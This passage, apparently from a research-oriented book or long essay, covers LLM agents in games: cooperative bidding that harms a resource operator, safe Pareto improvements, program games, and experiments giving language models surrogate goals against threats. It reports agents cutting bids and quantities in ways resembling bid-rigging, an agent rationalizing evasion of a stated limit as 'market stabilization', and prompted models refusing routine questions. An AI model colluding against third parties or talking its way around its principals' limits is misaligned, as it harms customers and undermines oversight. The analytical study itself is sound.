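The agents discussed so far had goals that mentioned only themselves. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents a prompt that encouraged cooperation, and it worked very well for the agents.

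In one of their games, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as capacity on a network. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. With two agents that each value the whole resource at 2, the first agent's payoff is

2 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

where x₁ is its own bid and x₂ is the other's. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and is left with 0.5 after paying.

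When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round only, agents running Google's Gemini Pro settled at this equilibrium. The cooperative prompt asked for the highest total over ten rounds and included detailed strategic advice. According to this advice, if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. Agents were also instructed to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that didn't. The agents cut their bids, and in one run the first agent reasoned that if both bid 0.1, each would make 0.90.

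The payoffs below include the operator that sells the resource and keeps the bids.

| | Both bid 0.5 | Both bid 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bidder | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Two bidders together | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Operator | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| All three | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The bidders gained 0.80 between them and the operator lost 0.80, so the bidders' cooperation created no value. A network operator would probably call the low bids bid-rigging. Yao and colleagues describe them as approaching the social optimum, which is correct by their definition because they add up only the bidders' payoffs.

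The coaching about punishment matters because the low bids are unstable. If one agent bids 0.1, the other profits most by bidding about 0.35, which earns it 1.21 and leaves the first agent with 0.35. The same temptation led Sol to charge $2.14.

In their other game, agents choose how much to buy, and the price equals the total quantity they demand. Two buyers who value each unit at 15 would each buy 5 units in equilibrium, at a price of 10. By the fifth round, the agents had each cut back to 3.75 units, which lowered the price to 7.5. Each buyer's payoff rose from 25 to about 28, while the seller's revenue fell from 100 to about 56.

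Yao and colleagues also tested how robust the cooperation was. When they made one agent's opponent buy more than its share, the agent retaliated, then forgave the opponent after a conciliatory move. The agent cooperated less as the end of the game approached, and in the last round it did what was best for itself. The buyers abruptly stopped cooperating if their valuations differed enough.

Groups of several agents cooperated when they could observe each other's individual choices but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total gave each agent all the information it needed to work out its own payoff. A market operator might therefore be able to discourage this kind of cooperation by publishing only totals. This would be an easy precaution to take, but agents that can email each other could easily get around it.

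### Who counts when agents cooperate?

An instruction to cooperate doesn't specify whom to cooperate with or whose losses matter. In the codebase experiment, the natural reading is to cooperate with the other agents, which would have helped nearly everyone because the agents were damaging each other's work and a system that all three users needed. In a market, the same instruction can mean that two sellers should stop competing.

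Outsiders can also lose more than the agents' principals gain. When the two firms in the quantity game restrain output together instead of each maximising its own profit, total output falls from 8 units to 6, the price rises from 7 to 9, and their combined profit rises from 32 to 36. Economists measure customers' benefit as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, which in this market is half the square of the total quantity sold. This benefit falls from 32 to 18. The owners gain 4 and their customers lose 14, mostly because those who still buy pay more, and partly because some who would have bought at 7 don't buy at 9.

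An agent told to maximise the sum of the two firms' profits would choose the restraint. Adding the customers' gains to the sum would correct this, but no owner would accept the result, because the total for everyone is highest when the price falls to the cost of 3 and the firms earn nothing. A principal can reasonably want its agent to pursue the company's profit while ruling out some ways of getting it.

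Third parties therefore need to be protected more through limits than through goals. A limit such as "never agree with a competitor on prices, quantities or customers" would allow a vending machine agent to haggle with suppliers and undercut its neighbours, but would rule out the $2.15 agreement. It would not rule out silent price-matching, and Fable 5's "market stabilization" shows how an agent might rationalize evading a limit stated in words. A company could also have ordinary software check messages to competitors, much as Liang and Xu recommend for contracts that would lose money, but this would not catch price-matching on a public board, which requires no message.

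In the meantime, customers get some protection when agents break their price-fixing agreements. Sol's agreement on drinks failed because nobody could hold Sol to it, and the cooperative bidders needed the threat of punishment to keep their bids low. Enforceable agreements would have prevented most of the fight among the three coding agents, but would also have kept the price of a drink at $2.15.

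## Safe Pareto improvements: new instructions that leave neither side worse off

Enforceable agreements can also cover the instructions that principals give their agents. Two principals could agree to change what their agents pursue so that a failed negotiation does less harm, but each would worry that the change favours the other side. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed changes that leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have. Nobody then has to predict how the negotiation would have gone. The principals change the objectives together and want their delegates to bargain just as they would have under the original instructions, whereas in strategic delegation an owner changes a manager's objective to make a rival back down.

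### The demand game

In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission and tells it to do whatever is best for the country. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
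|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country is better off with an army whatever the other does. The unarmed options are therefore strictly dominated, and neither commission will choose them. That leaves the four cells in the top left. Each country would like to demand while the other refrains, but if both demand, they go to war.

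The parliaments can't tell which of these four outcomes their commissions will reach. They could agree to settle for 1 point each, but a parliament that expects its commission to win the desert would be trading 2 points for 1, and both parliaments might expect to win, or claim to.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to have both commissions leave the armies at home and treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were a war. The commissions then play this game:

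| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, leader | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed contest, so the commissions should make the same choices. If Aliceland's commission would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia's would have refrained, they still do so, and Aliceland still gets the desert. The outcome changes only when both demand it. The commissions count that clash as −3, but the countries actually get 1 each, because two leaders making the same claim do not start a war.

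In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country averages 0.75 points, compared with 1 under the new instructions. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, though, because neither country does worse with the new instructions, however often the commissions would have clashed.

Each country's instructions have to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and take 5 points. Each country therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions if the other commission has matching ones, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. A country that breaks the arrangement can then get at most 0, by sending an army without demanding the desert, while the new instructions never give it less than 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional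 instructions like these can sustain any safe Pareto improvement, as long as the original instructions would give each principal at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it.

### What makes an improvement safe

Call the original game Γ and the game under the new instructions Γˢ. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the delegates reach in Γ, and let u list what the principals really get from an outcome. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

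u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every principal. It is a strict one if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. An ordinary agreement might only raise everyone's average, leaving some principals worse off in particular cases.

The definition covers only the principals who take part. Two sellers could use the same method to make their price wars harmless to themselves, and their customers would lose the low prices.

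Showing that an improvement is safe requires knowing something about how the delegates' play in one game relates to their play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose strictly dominated options, and that removing those options does not affect their other choices. They also assume that delegates play equivalent games the same way once those options are removed. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if relabelling the options and changing the scale or zero point of each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

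Delegates like this are at least possible. Each one could have a book with a page for every kind of game, and play the move listed on that page. Equivalent games would share a page, so the delegate would play the war and its harmless copy in the same way.

Real delegates may pay more attention to labels. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out because of its name or context. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as part of the game, so the assumption would not apply to two games whose contexts differ, which protects the assumption but makes it less useful. A language model may well treat a "clash of leaders" more lightly than a "war" with the same payoffs, just as the word "welfare" may have made models more peaceful in Welfare Diplomacy. An experimenter could test this by giving the same models both versions many times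 and comparing how often they clash.

The assumption about dominated options can also fail if delegates can make binding commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. An agent that negotiates with the same supplier every month might accept a bad result now to build a reputation. In their paper's journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no interests that conflict with their principals'.

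Sometimes only one principal has to change its instructions. In one example, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. The first robot can steal from the resource, and the second can guard it, which slows both robots down. By default, the first steals and the second guards. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell the robot to value the projects as it would if it were stealing. The second robot then has no reason to guard, and both owners gain at least 1 point whichever projects the robots choose. Surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something the principal does not value, are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

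### How hard it is to find one

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players. Checking a proposed improvement is easy once someone shows which new outcome replaces which old one, but no known method finds improvements quickly in every large game. Finding one requires fitting a copy of the game the delegates would actually play into the full game, so that each outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone.

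The search is manageable for small games. If a game has m options in total and l of them remain after dominated options are removed, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps. The demand game has eight options, of which four remain, so the search takes about 4,000 steps. With 100 options and 20 remaining, it would take on the order of 10⁴⁰ steps.

A computer can solve the problem quickly if the delegates can coordinate more closely. The delegates choose between meaningless tokens, and the principals decide in advance which real outcome, or lottery over outcomes, each pair of tokens produces. The principals then only have to check whether at least one outcome the delegates might reach could be improved.

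However, requiring safety can rule out agreements that would raise both principals' average payoffs. Suppose one of two principals will win outright, 4 points to 0, with each equally likely to win. An agreement to take 3 points each would raise both averages from 2 to 3, but it is not safe, because whoever would have won gets 3 instead of 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game of this kind in which no safe improvement can match the agreement.

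### Programs that renegotiate

Many principals, however, act on beliefs about what the other side will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether such principals would also adopt safe improvements. It studies program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can make cooperation stable.

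Agents that can read each other's code may still fail to reach a deal. Suppose two principals each have an AI assistant to arrange a meeting between them. Each assistant chooses one of three slots, and if their choices differ, the principals don't meet and both get nothing. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 points to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 gives each principal 1 point.

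Each principal might expect the other's program to ask for its favourite slot but give way to a program that never concedes. Each principal's best response is then to submit a program that never concedes. If both do this, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and the principals don't meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It first checks whether its counterpart is also built to renegotiate. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both programs' rules give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default. The programs make these checks before acting, so when their rules agree, they never act out the failed negotiation. In the scheduling example, both rules might replace any mismatch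 with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 point instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation to any program a principal would otherwise use cannot lower its expected payoff, provided the principal is certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. Under that condition, a principal has no reason to refuse renegotiation for fear of losing bargaining power. The outcome changes only if both programs renegotiate and choose the same replacement, which is at least as good for the principal as the original. Principals who prefer to include renegotiation when it does not lower their expected payoff will therefore always include it.

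### Which improvement?

A game can have several safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which to use. In the demand game, a second improvement might make the clash harmless by having Aliceland peacefully annex the desert whenever both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia the original, so the two could end up bargaining over the choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a principal can accept whichever improvement the other side asks for, provided it can't be safely improved further. The principal gives up a chance at the version it likes best, but is still no worse off than with no agreement. If the game is symmetric, a symmetric improvement may also be an obvious choice.

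DiGiovanni and colleagues found a way for a principal to concede less. Each program lists a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single replacement, and the programs choose an efficient outcome that is on both lists. The first assistant could list slot 1 and every outcome that is no better for either side than slot 1, including slot 3. It may then get its favourite slot if the other program allows it, and can fall back on slot 3 if not. Each list can depend on the other program, because always including slot 3 could replace a better outcome the programs would have agreed on.

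This leads to a guaranteed minimum payoff, or floor, for each principal. The floor is the principal's payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes have payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each principal's floor is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any program that risks leaving its principal below the floor, there is another that the principal likes at least as well. If both principals switch to these programs, each gets at least its floor, however aggressively they bargain.

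The proof assumes that principals are certain that adding these fallback outcomes will not cause a harmful change in the other program's list. This is plausible because the fallback outcomes give the other side no more than its own floor, or what it would have got anyway if that is higher, so it has little to gain by holding out for them. Principals lack this assurance if they offer more, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be raised in general.

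The floor's value depends on the negotiation. For the retailer and supplier whose three efficient deals give them (70, 20), (55, 55) and (20, 70), each side's floor is 20, twice what it gets from an impasse. But if two parties can divide 100 points in any proportion, giving everything to one side is efficient, so each party's floor is 0 and the theorem guarantees them no more than they would get without a deal.

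### Checking that the other side keeps its promise

Both proposals require a lot of transparency. A parliament has to be sure that the other country's commission treats a harmless clash like a war. In program games, each program can read the other's code exactly and recognise whether it is built to renegotiate, but DiGiovanni and colleagues call this an idealised framework. A rival cannot simply read a language model's objective from its files.

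Conditional instructions also make misreadings dangerous. If a commission in the demand game wrongly concludes that its counterpart lacks the matching instructions, it has orders to demand the desert with an army. Transparency can also help aggressive bargainers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that an agent that can prove how it makes decisions can make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive to make.

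In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) replace promises about objectives with promises about actions, which others can check afterwards. In their example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. Each could also claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, but a country that did this alone would face international outrage and lose badly.

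The countries agree to play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have committed in advance to a lottery over real actions for each pair of words, and they carry out the lottery for the pair revealed. If they use a public source of randomness, anyone can check that they did what the lottery required. A court could enforce the agreement, or the countries could keep to it to protect their reputations.

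| Choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, which does not fit this formula. The −4 shown here comes from an even lottery between both countries announcing and both sending navies. The lotteries can improve on the default because they include outcomes in which both countries claim the whole passage, which neither would risk alone. One of these outcomes gives 8 to the first country and −1 to the second, and another gives the reverse. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of the former and a one-third chance of the latter produces the (5, 2) in the table.

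If both countries expected to win about 5 points, they could not have agreed on a single outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 points in total. The token game works without resolving that disagreement. It also does not require either side to make decisions in a particular way, so it would suit people, governments or language models whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study simpler commitments, such as promising never to use certain options. These promises are easy to understand, but deciding whether a game has a suitable set of them is again NP-complete. For token games that use lotteries, a computer can find the answer efficiently.

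### Will cheaper clashes make everyone tougher?

Making a failed negotiation less harmful can leave both sides worse off, because each has less reason to avoid one. In the earlier example, two principals dividing 100 points each sent a tough agent one time in five. They averaged 48 points when a clash left both with nothing. Suppose an agreement instead gives each side 30 points after a clash. If they went on choosing as before, their average would rise to 49.2. But toughness is now less risky, and in the new equilibrium each sends a tough agent half the time. A tough agent then averages 30 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.5 = 45 points, as does a flexible one, so both principals get less than the 48 they averaged without the agreement.

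In the demand game, the new instructions guard against this by requiring the commissions to treat a clash as seriously as before. If the commissions went by the countries' real payoffs instead, demanding the desert would always be better than refraining, so both would demand it. Each country would then get 1 point, and a country that would otherwise have won the desert would be worse off.

That safeguard applies to the delegates, but the principals still know how much harm a clash would really do. Knowing that a clash will be harmless, a parliament could appoint a more belligerent commission, or a company could switch to a more stubborn model. The principals would therefore have to fix their choice of delegates before agreeing on the new instructions, and be able to detect a later replacement.

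DiGiovanni and colleagues do not fully answer this objection either. They show that adding renegotiation to a given program is harmless if each principal's beliefs about the other's program stay fixed, but not that principals would write equally accommodating defaults once everyone expected renegotiation. In the scheduling game, a principal who yields gets 1 point, as does one who insists and ends up at slot 3. Neither has a reason to yield, so both may insist and get 1 point each, though a coin toss between the first two slots would give them an average of 2 each.

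Token games handle this better. In the sea passage example, winning instead of sharing gains a side 3 points by default and 1.8 in the token game. Clashing instead of yielding loses it 10 points by default and 6 in the token game. Both differences shrink by 40%, so boldness is exactly as tempting as before, and nobody has to pretend that a clash is worse than it is. However, a clash still does some harm.

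Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a way to keep the full penalty for a clash without wasting it. Suppose two players each lose 9 points if both are aggressive and get 3 each if neither is. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Every outcome except the clash totals 6 points. The players agree to act out their dispute with tokens. If both choose aggression, they carry out a peaceful outcome instead, but make payments that leave each of them at −9. The 24 points this frees up go to an outsider who bought the right to them in advance.

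In equilibrium, each player is aggressive one time in six, so a clash happens one time in 36 and the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The players split the price, which raises each one's average from about 2.67 to 3, the most they could achieve together. Their incentives stay the same because they still lose as much from a clash as before.

The outsider, however, now profits from clashes, so in a real market it would have a reason to provoke them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule this out by assuming that the outsider cannot influence the game. They also assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale and do not learn the price until they have finished playing.

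### How many games have room for one?

The original method builds the harmless copy from options that nobody would otherwise use. The demand game has unarmed options that serve this purpose, but many contests have no spare options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the players can make up for this. In one such contest, each side loses 9 points in a clash, and payments allow a safe improvement that reduces the first player's loss to 6 without changing any of the second player's payoffs. With an outside buyer who thinks a wasteful outcome is possible, safe improvements exist in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

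To estimate how common the other kinds are, the researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and with larger gains. Ruling out more options as irrational, namely those worse than some random mixture of others, raised the proportion of games with a safe improvement by 11% to 53%, depending on the method.

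Random payoffs are a poor guide to actual negotiations, where interests conflict in more regular ways. The results also assume payments without fees or budget limits, which is more realistic for two large companies than for a shopper with $100. Payments make safe improvements more common, but they also tend to make it harder to choose among them, because the players can use payments to shift the gains from one side to the other. The original method, which changes the delegates' objectives, tended to leave the principals with less to disagree about.

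## Surrogate goals: turning threats away from what the principal values

In the demand game, both parliaments had to rewrite their commissions' instructions, but one principal can set up a surrogate goal alone. A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement in which the principal gives its agent something extra to care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent has a harmless target. Baumann (2017) coined the term in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld from the year before.

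In Baumann's deliberately odd example, someone who fears death threats decides to care very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If the victim refuses, the extortionist may make it, but nobody dies.

### Burning $100 instead of spending it on attack ads

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial example. Alice tells Bob's agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Suppose Bob has made his agent care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, just as if it had given in to the original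 threat. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

To see who gains, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and the ads would do $500 of damage. Bob's agent gives in to half of such threats, and Alice carries out the rest.

| Alice's threat | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on ads | +$100 | −$400 |
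| Burn $100 | +$100 | −$150 |

Alice does equally well either way, because she wins just as often and pays the same when she loses. Bob still loses $150 on average from the times his agent gives in, which a surrogate goal doesn't prevent, but he no longer suffers the ads. He also doesn't have to estimate what Alice expects to get from threatening him, as he would if he instead offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

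Equal concern gives Alice no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so she might threaten to run the ads out of habit. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If the agent treats burning $95 as seriously as $100 of ads, Alice's average rises to $102.50 when she threatens to burn money, so she should choose that threat. Another remedy is to make the agent a little less likely to give in to threats of ads. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a rival who has never heard of surrogate goals will threaten the ads anyway, and will then face an agent that refuses more often than Bob originally wanted.

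### Matching the cost of the two threats

The swap is only fair to Alice if the ads are worth nothing to her except as a threat, which is unlikely for a competitor in the same market. If $100 of attack ads would also bring her $40 in new business, their net cost is $60, and she will prefer threatening to run ads to threatening to burn $100. Bob's agent would have to take a threat to burn $60 as seriously as a threat to run $100 of ads, and Bob may not know the right figure.

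Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a problem of private information. The obvious solution is to make the surrogate threat cheap enough to appeal even to rivals with a hidden reason to prefer the original, but this also gives every other rival a cheaper threat. If Bob sets the figure at $60, a rival whose ads bring in no business can put the same pressure on his agent for $40 less. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the case where the hidden drawbacks include damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties.

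Costs can also differ in the other direction. Alice might be sued for libel over the ads but not for burning her own money, so the surrogate goal makes Bob easier to threaten. Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. Making them more attractive encourages extortion, and making them less attractive gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts the goal.

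The problem is even worse with a stranger who could not otherwise have threatened Bob at all. Someone with $100 but no way to reach Bob's customers cannot credibly threaten to run negative ads, but can still burn the $100. To stay neutral, the agent has to consider what this particular person could otherwise have done. Baumann similarly proposes a rule that chooses a surrogate goal to fit the circumstances instead of a single fixed goal, though he does not say how to construct such a rule.

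The surrogate also has to leave the threatener no reason to add the original threat. Baumann worries that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes might threaten to kill the victim as well as make the sphere. He therefore prefers a surrogate that can be made worse, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is. Burning money works well because Alice can always threaten to burn more, such as $200. It works less well if the original threat would have hurt several people. For example, attack ads might also hurt Bob's suppliers, who could urge him to give in. The suppliers have no reason to care about burned money unless their own agents have matching surrogate goals.

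### Making an invented goal believable

Alice will only threaten to burn money if she believes the threat will influence Bob's agent. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the surrogate goal is a bluff and the agent would ignore her. In the example above, her chance of success with the burning threat falls from 50% to 40% and her average result falls from $100 to $60, so she will go back to threatening to run ads.

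The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target can compensate a threatener who doubts the surrogate goal is genuine by making the surrogate threat cheaper. That would be expensive here. To make the two threats equally attractive to Alice, the agent would have to treat the burning of about $33 as seriously as $100 of ads. If the goal is genuine, Alice would then average about $133 from threatening Bob, a third more than before.

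If Alice doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, Bob is no worse off than he was without it, because his agent still cares about the ads and responds to them as before. But once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like to overrule his agent and let her burn it, since that doesn't harm him. If Alice expects him to do this, she will threaten him with the ads instead. Bob therefore has to give up the power to intervene, like Schelling's buyer whose board cannot meet.

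Like the parliaments in the demand game, Bob would be tempted to choose a tougher agent once he knew that a clash would be harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the surrogate goal should come before any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent making them has something to lose if the rival carries out a threat.

Baumann also considers a version in which carrying out the threat would benefit the principal. For example, Bob could give his agent the goal of preventing Alice from giving $100 to his favourite charity. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle. It also gives Bob an even stronger reason to overrule the agent, because he would benefit each time it refused to give in.

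A surrogate goal is also hard to prove to rivals, because people usually judge what someone cares about by watching what they do. Baumann points out that a good surrogate goal should not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. Bob doesn't want his agent spending money to stop strangers from burning their own money. But an agent that never acts on the goal gives rivals no evidence that the goal exists. The agent could spend a little on the goal to prove its sincerity, at Bob's expense, or Bob could let outsiders inspect how the agent works.

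An agent might also want to get rid of its surrogate goal. Once it truly minds money being burned, it has the same reason Bob had to protect what it cares about, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently came up with a similar idea, thought this problem made the idea fail. Baumann thinks the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, but admits he doesn't know how to implement this well. The problem is less pressing for a language model that cannot rewrite its own instructions.

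### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat threats to burn money as seriously as ordinary threats. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, and people then checked these in two rounds and corrected most of them. Each scenario has three threats that cost the threatener the same. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the default threat, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate threat, it will burn its own money. The third threat is pointless, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model has to recommend whether to give in.

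The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to treat $1,000 burned in a threat exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The prompt includes examples of what does and doesn't count as a surrogate threat.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on example responses. In the simplest version, the researchers recorded how the model responded to a default threat, then trained it to give the same response to the matching surrogate threat.
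- **Three-step scaffolding** uses ordinary software to query the model up to three times. The first query asks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the second asks the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat the person would otherwise have made. The third asks how to respond to the rewritten text.
- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation** does the same, using a model specially trained for the rewriting step.

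The three queries are separate conversations, so the query about whether to give in does not mention that the original threat was to burn money. If it did, the model might refuse on the grounds that the user has nothing to fear. If the first two steps work perfectly, this separation guarantees the same response that the ordinary threat would have received, whereas the prompting method does not guarantee this.

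The models needed prompting to behave sensibly before a surrogate goal was added. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, so they would have treated both kinds of threat alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long standard prompt telling the models to act rationally for the user, ignore threats that would not harm the user, and give in to highly effective ones.

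### How closely the responses matched

A model should give in to a surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the default threat in the same scenario. To measure this, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and estimated the average across scenarios of

(p_surrogate − p_default)²

where p_default is the original model's probability of giving in to the default threat, and p_surrogate is the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change. If a model gave in to ScamCo's rumours half the time and to its burning money 30% of the time, that scenario would contribute 0.04. Comparing scenario by scenario is stricter than comparing overall rates, because a model could give in to the right number of threats but choose the wrong ones.

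With only 20 responses, chance can produce large differences. Two batches from a model that gives in exactly half the time have an expected squared difference of 0.025, although the true difference is zero. The researchers subtract an estimate of this noise, so some of their results are slightly negative. A true average squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

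Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, three-step scaffolding was a close second, and prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left the models' responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, whereas prompting altered them. On pointless threats, scaffolding did well with every model and fine-tuning generally did too, but prompting's effect varied by model.

The comparison between the two best methods is less certain than that ranking suggests. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the standard three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The usable scaffolding results therefore come mostly from stronger models, including GPT-4.

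Training a model on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve how the model already responded to threats, whether or not it responded well.

### Side effects when nobody is making a threat

An agent that dislikes burned money might let that dislike affect its decisions even when nobody is making a threat. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 generate scenarios in which banknotes might burn but there is no threat, and kept 1,216 after filtering. In 950 of these the danger is accidental, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money deliberately, often as performance art. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did before it was given the goal.

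| Method | Approximate change in how often the model acts to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with reasoning before the answer | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning combined with the prompt | About 9 points |
| Prompting, with no reasoning | More than 10 points |

Scaffolding does best because it passes a text along unchanged unless the first step detects a threat to burn money. Its remaining errors should come mainly from false alarms.

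The researchers also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on the scores. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024, much worse at some tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall much, but the prompt made it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. A company would not want its purchasing agent to refuse routine questions as a side effect of preparing it for an unusual kind of extortion.

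### Would it work against a real rival?

The test is good evidence that a language model can respond to two kinds of threat in the same way without much damage to its other behaviour, which Bob needs for his side of the arrangement. It provides little evidence about Alice's side, because the threats were scripted. No rival had to choose between threatening to spread rumours and threatening to burn money, or be convinced that the surrogate goal was real. A better experiment would let a second agent choose its threats, tell it how Bob's agent works, and record which threats it made and how much it gained. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract.

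The scenarios also made the agent's task easier. Before any threat is made, ScamCo's story mentions the cost of spreading rumours, so a model translating the threat to burn money can find the alternative in the text. In practice, the agent would have to work out what ScamCo could have done instead, and ScamCo would benefit if the agent overestimated it.

Limiting the answers to giving in or refusing avoided another difficulty. A real agent might also haggle, call the police, or respond to a threat of attack ads by planning positive ads, and it's unclear what the equivalent of positive ads would be for a threat to burn money. If the agent could give such responses, the three-step method would need a fourth step to turn its response to the imaginary threat into a sensible response to the real one. Otherwise, the agent might say "please don't spread those rumours" to someone threatening to burn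 money, which would quickly reveal that something was wrong.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the poor results for prompting may be out of date. Newer models follow complicated instructions better, but they may also be quicker to notice that burning money does the user no harm. Prompting may also have done poorly in this experiment because the instructions conflicted. The standard prompt gave a threat to waste one's own resources on useless actions as an example of a threat to ignore. The surrogate-goal prompt then told the model to take this kind of threat seriously, and that the new instructions took priority.

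The models' original tendency to give in to pointless threats also matters outside the experiment. An agent that gives in to threats about pineapple pizzas deflects threats from its principal, but it will also give money to anyone who threatens to bake one. Before adding a surrogate goal, a company should check that its agent can tell real threats from pointless ones.

### Refusing every threat

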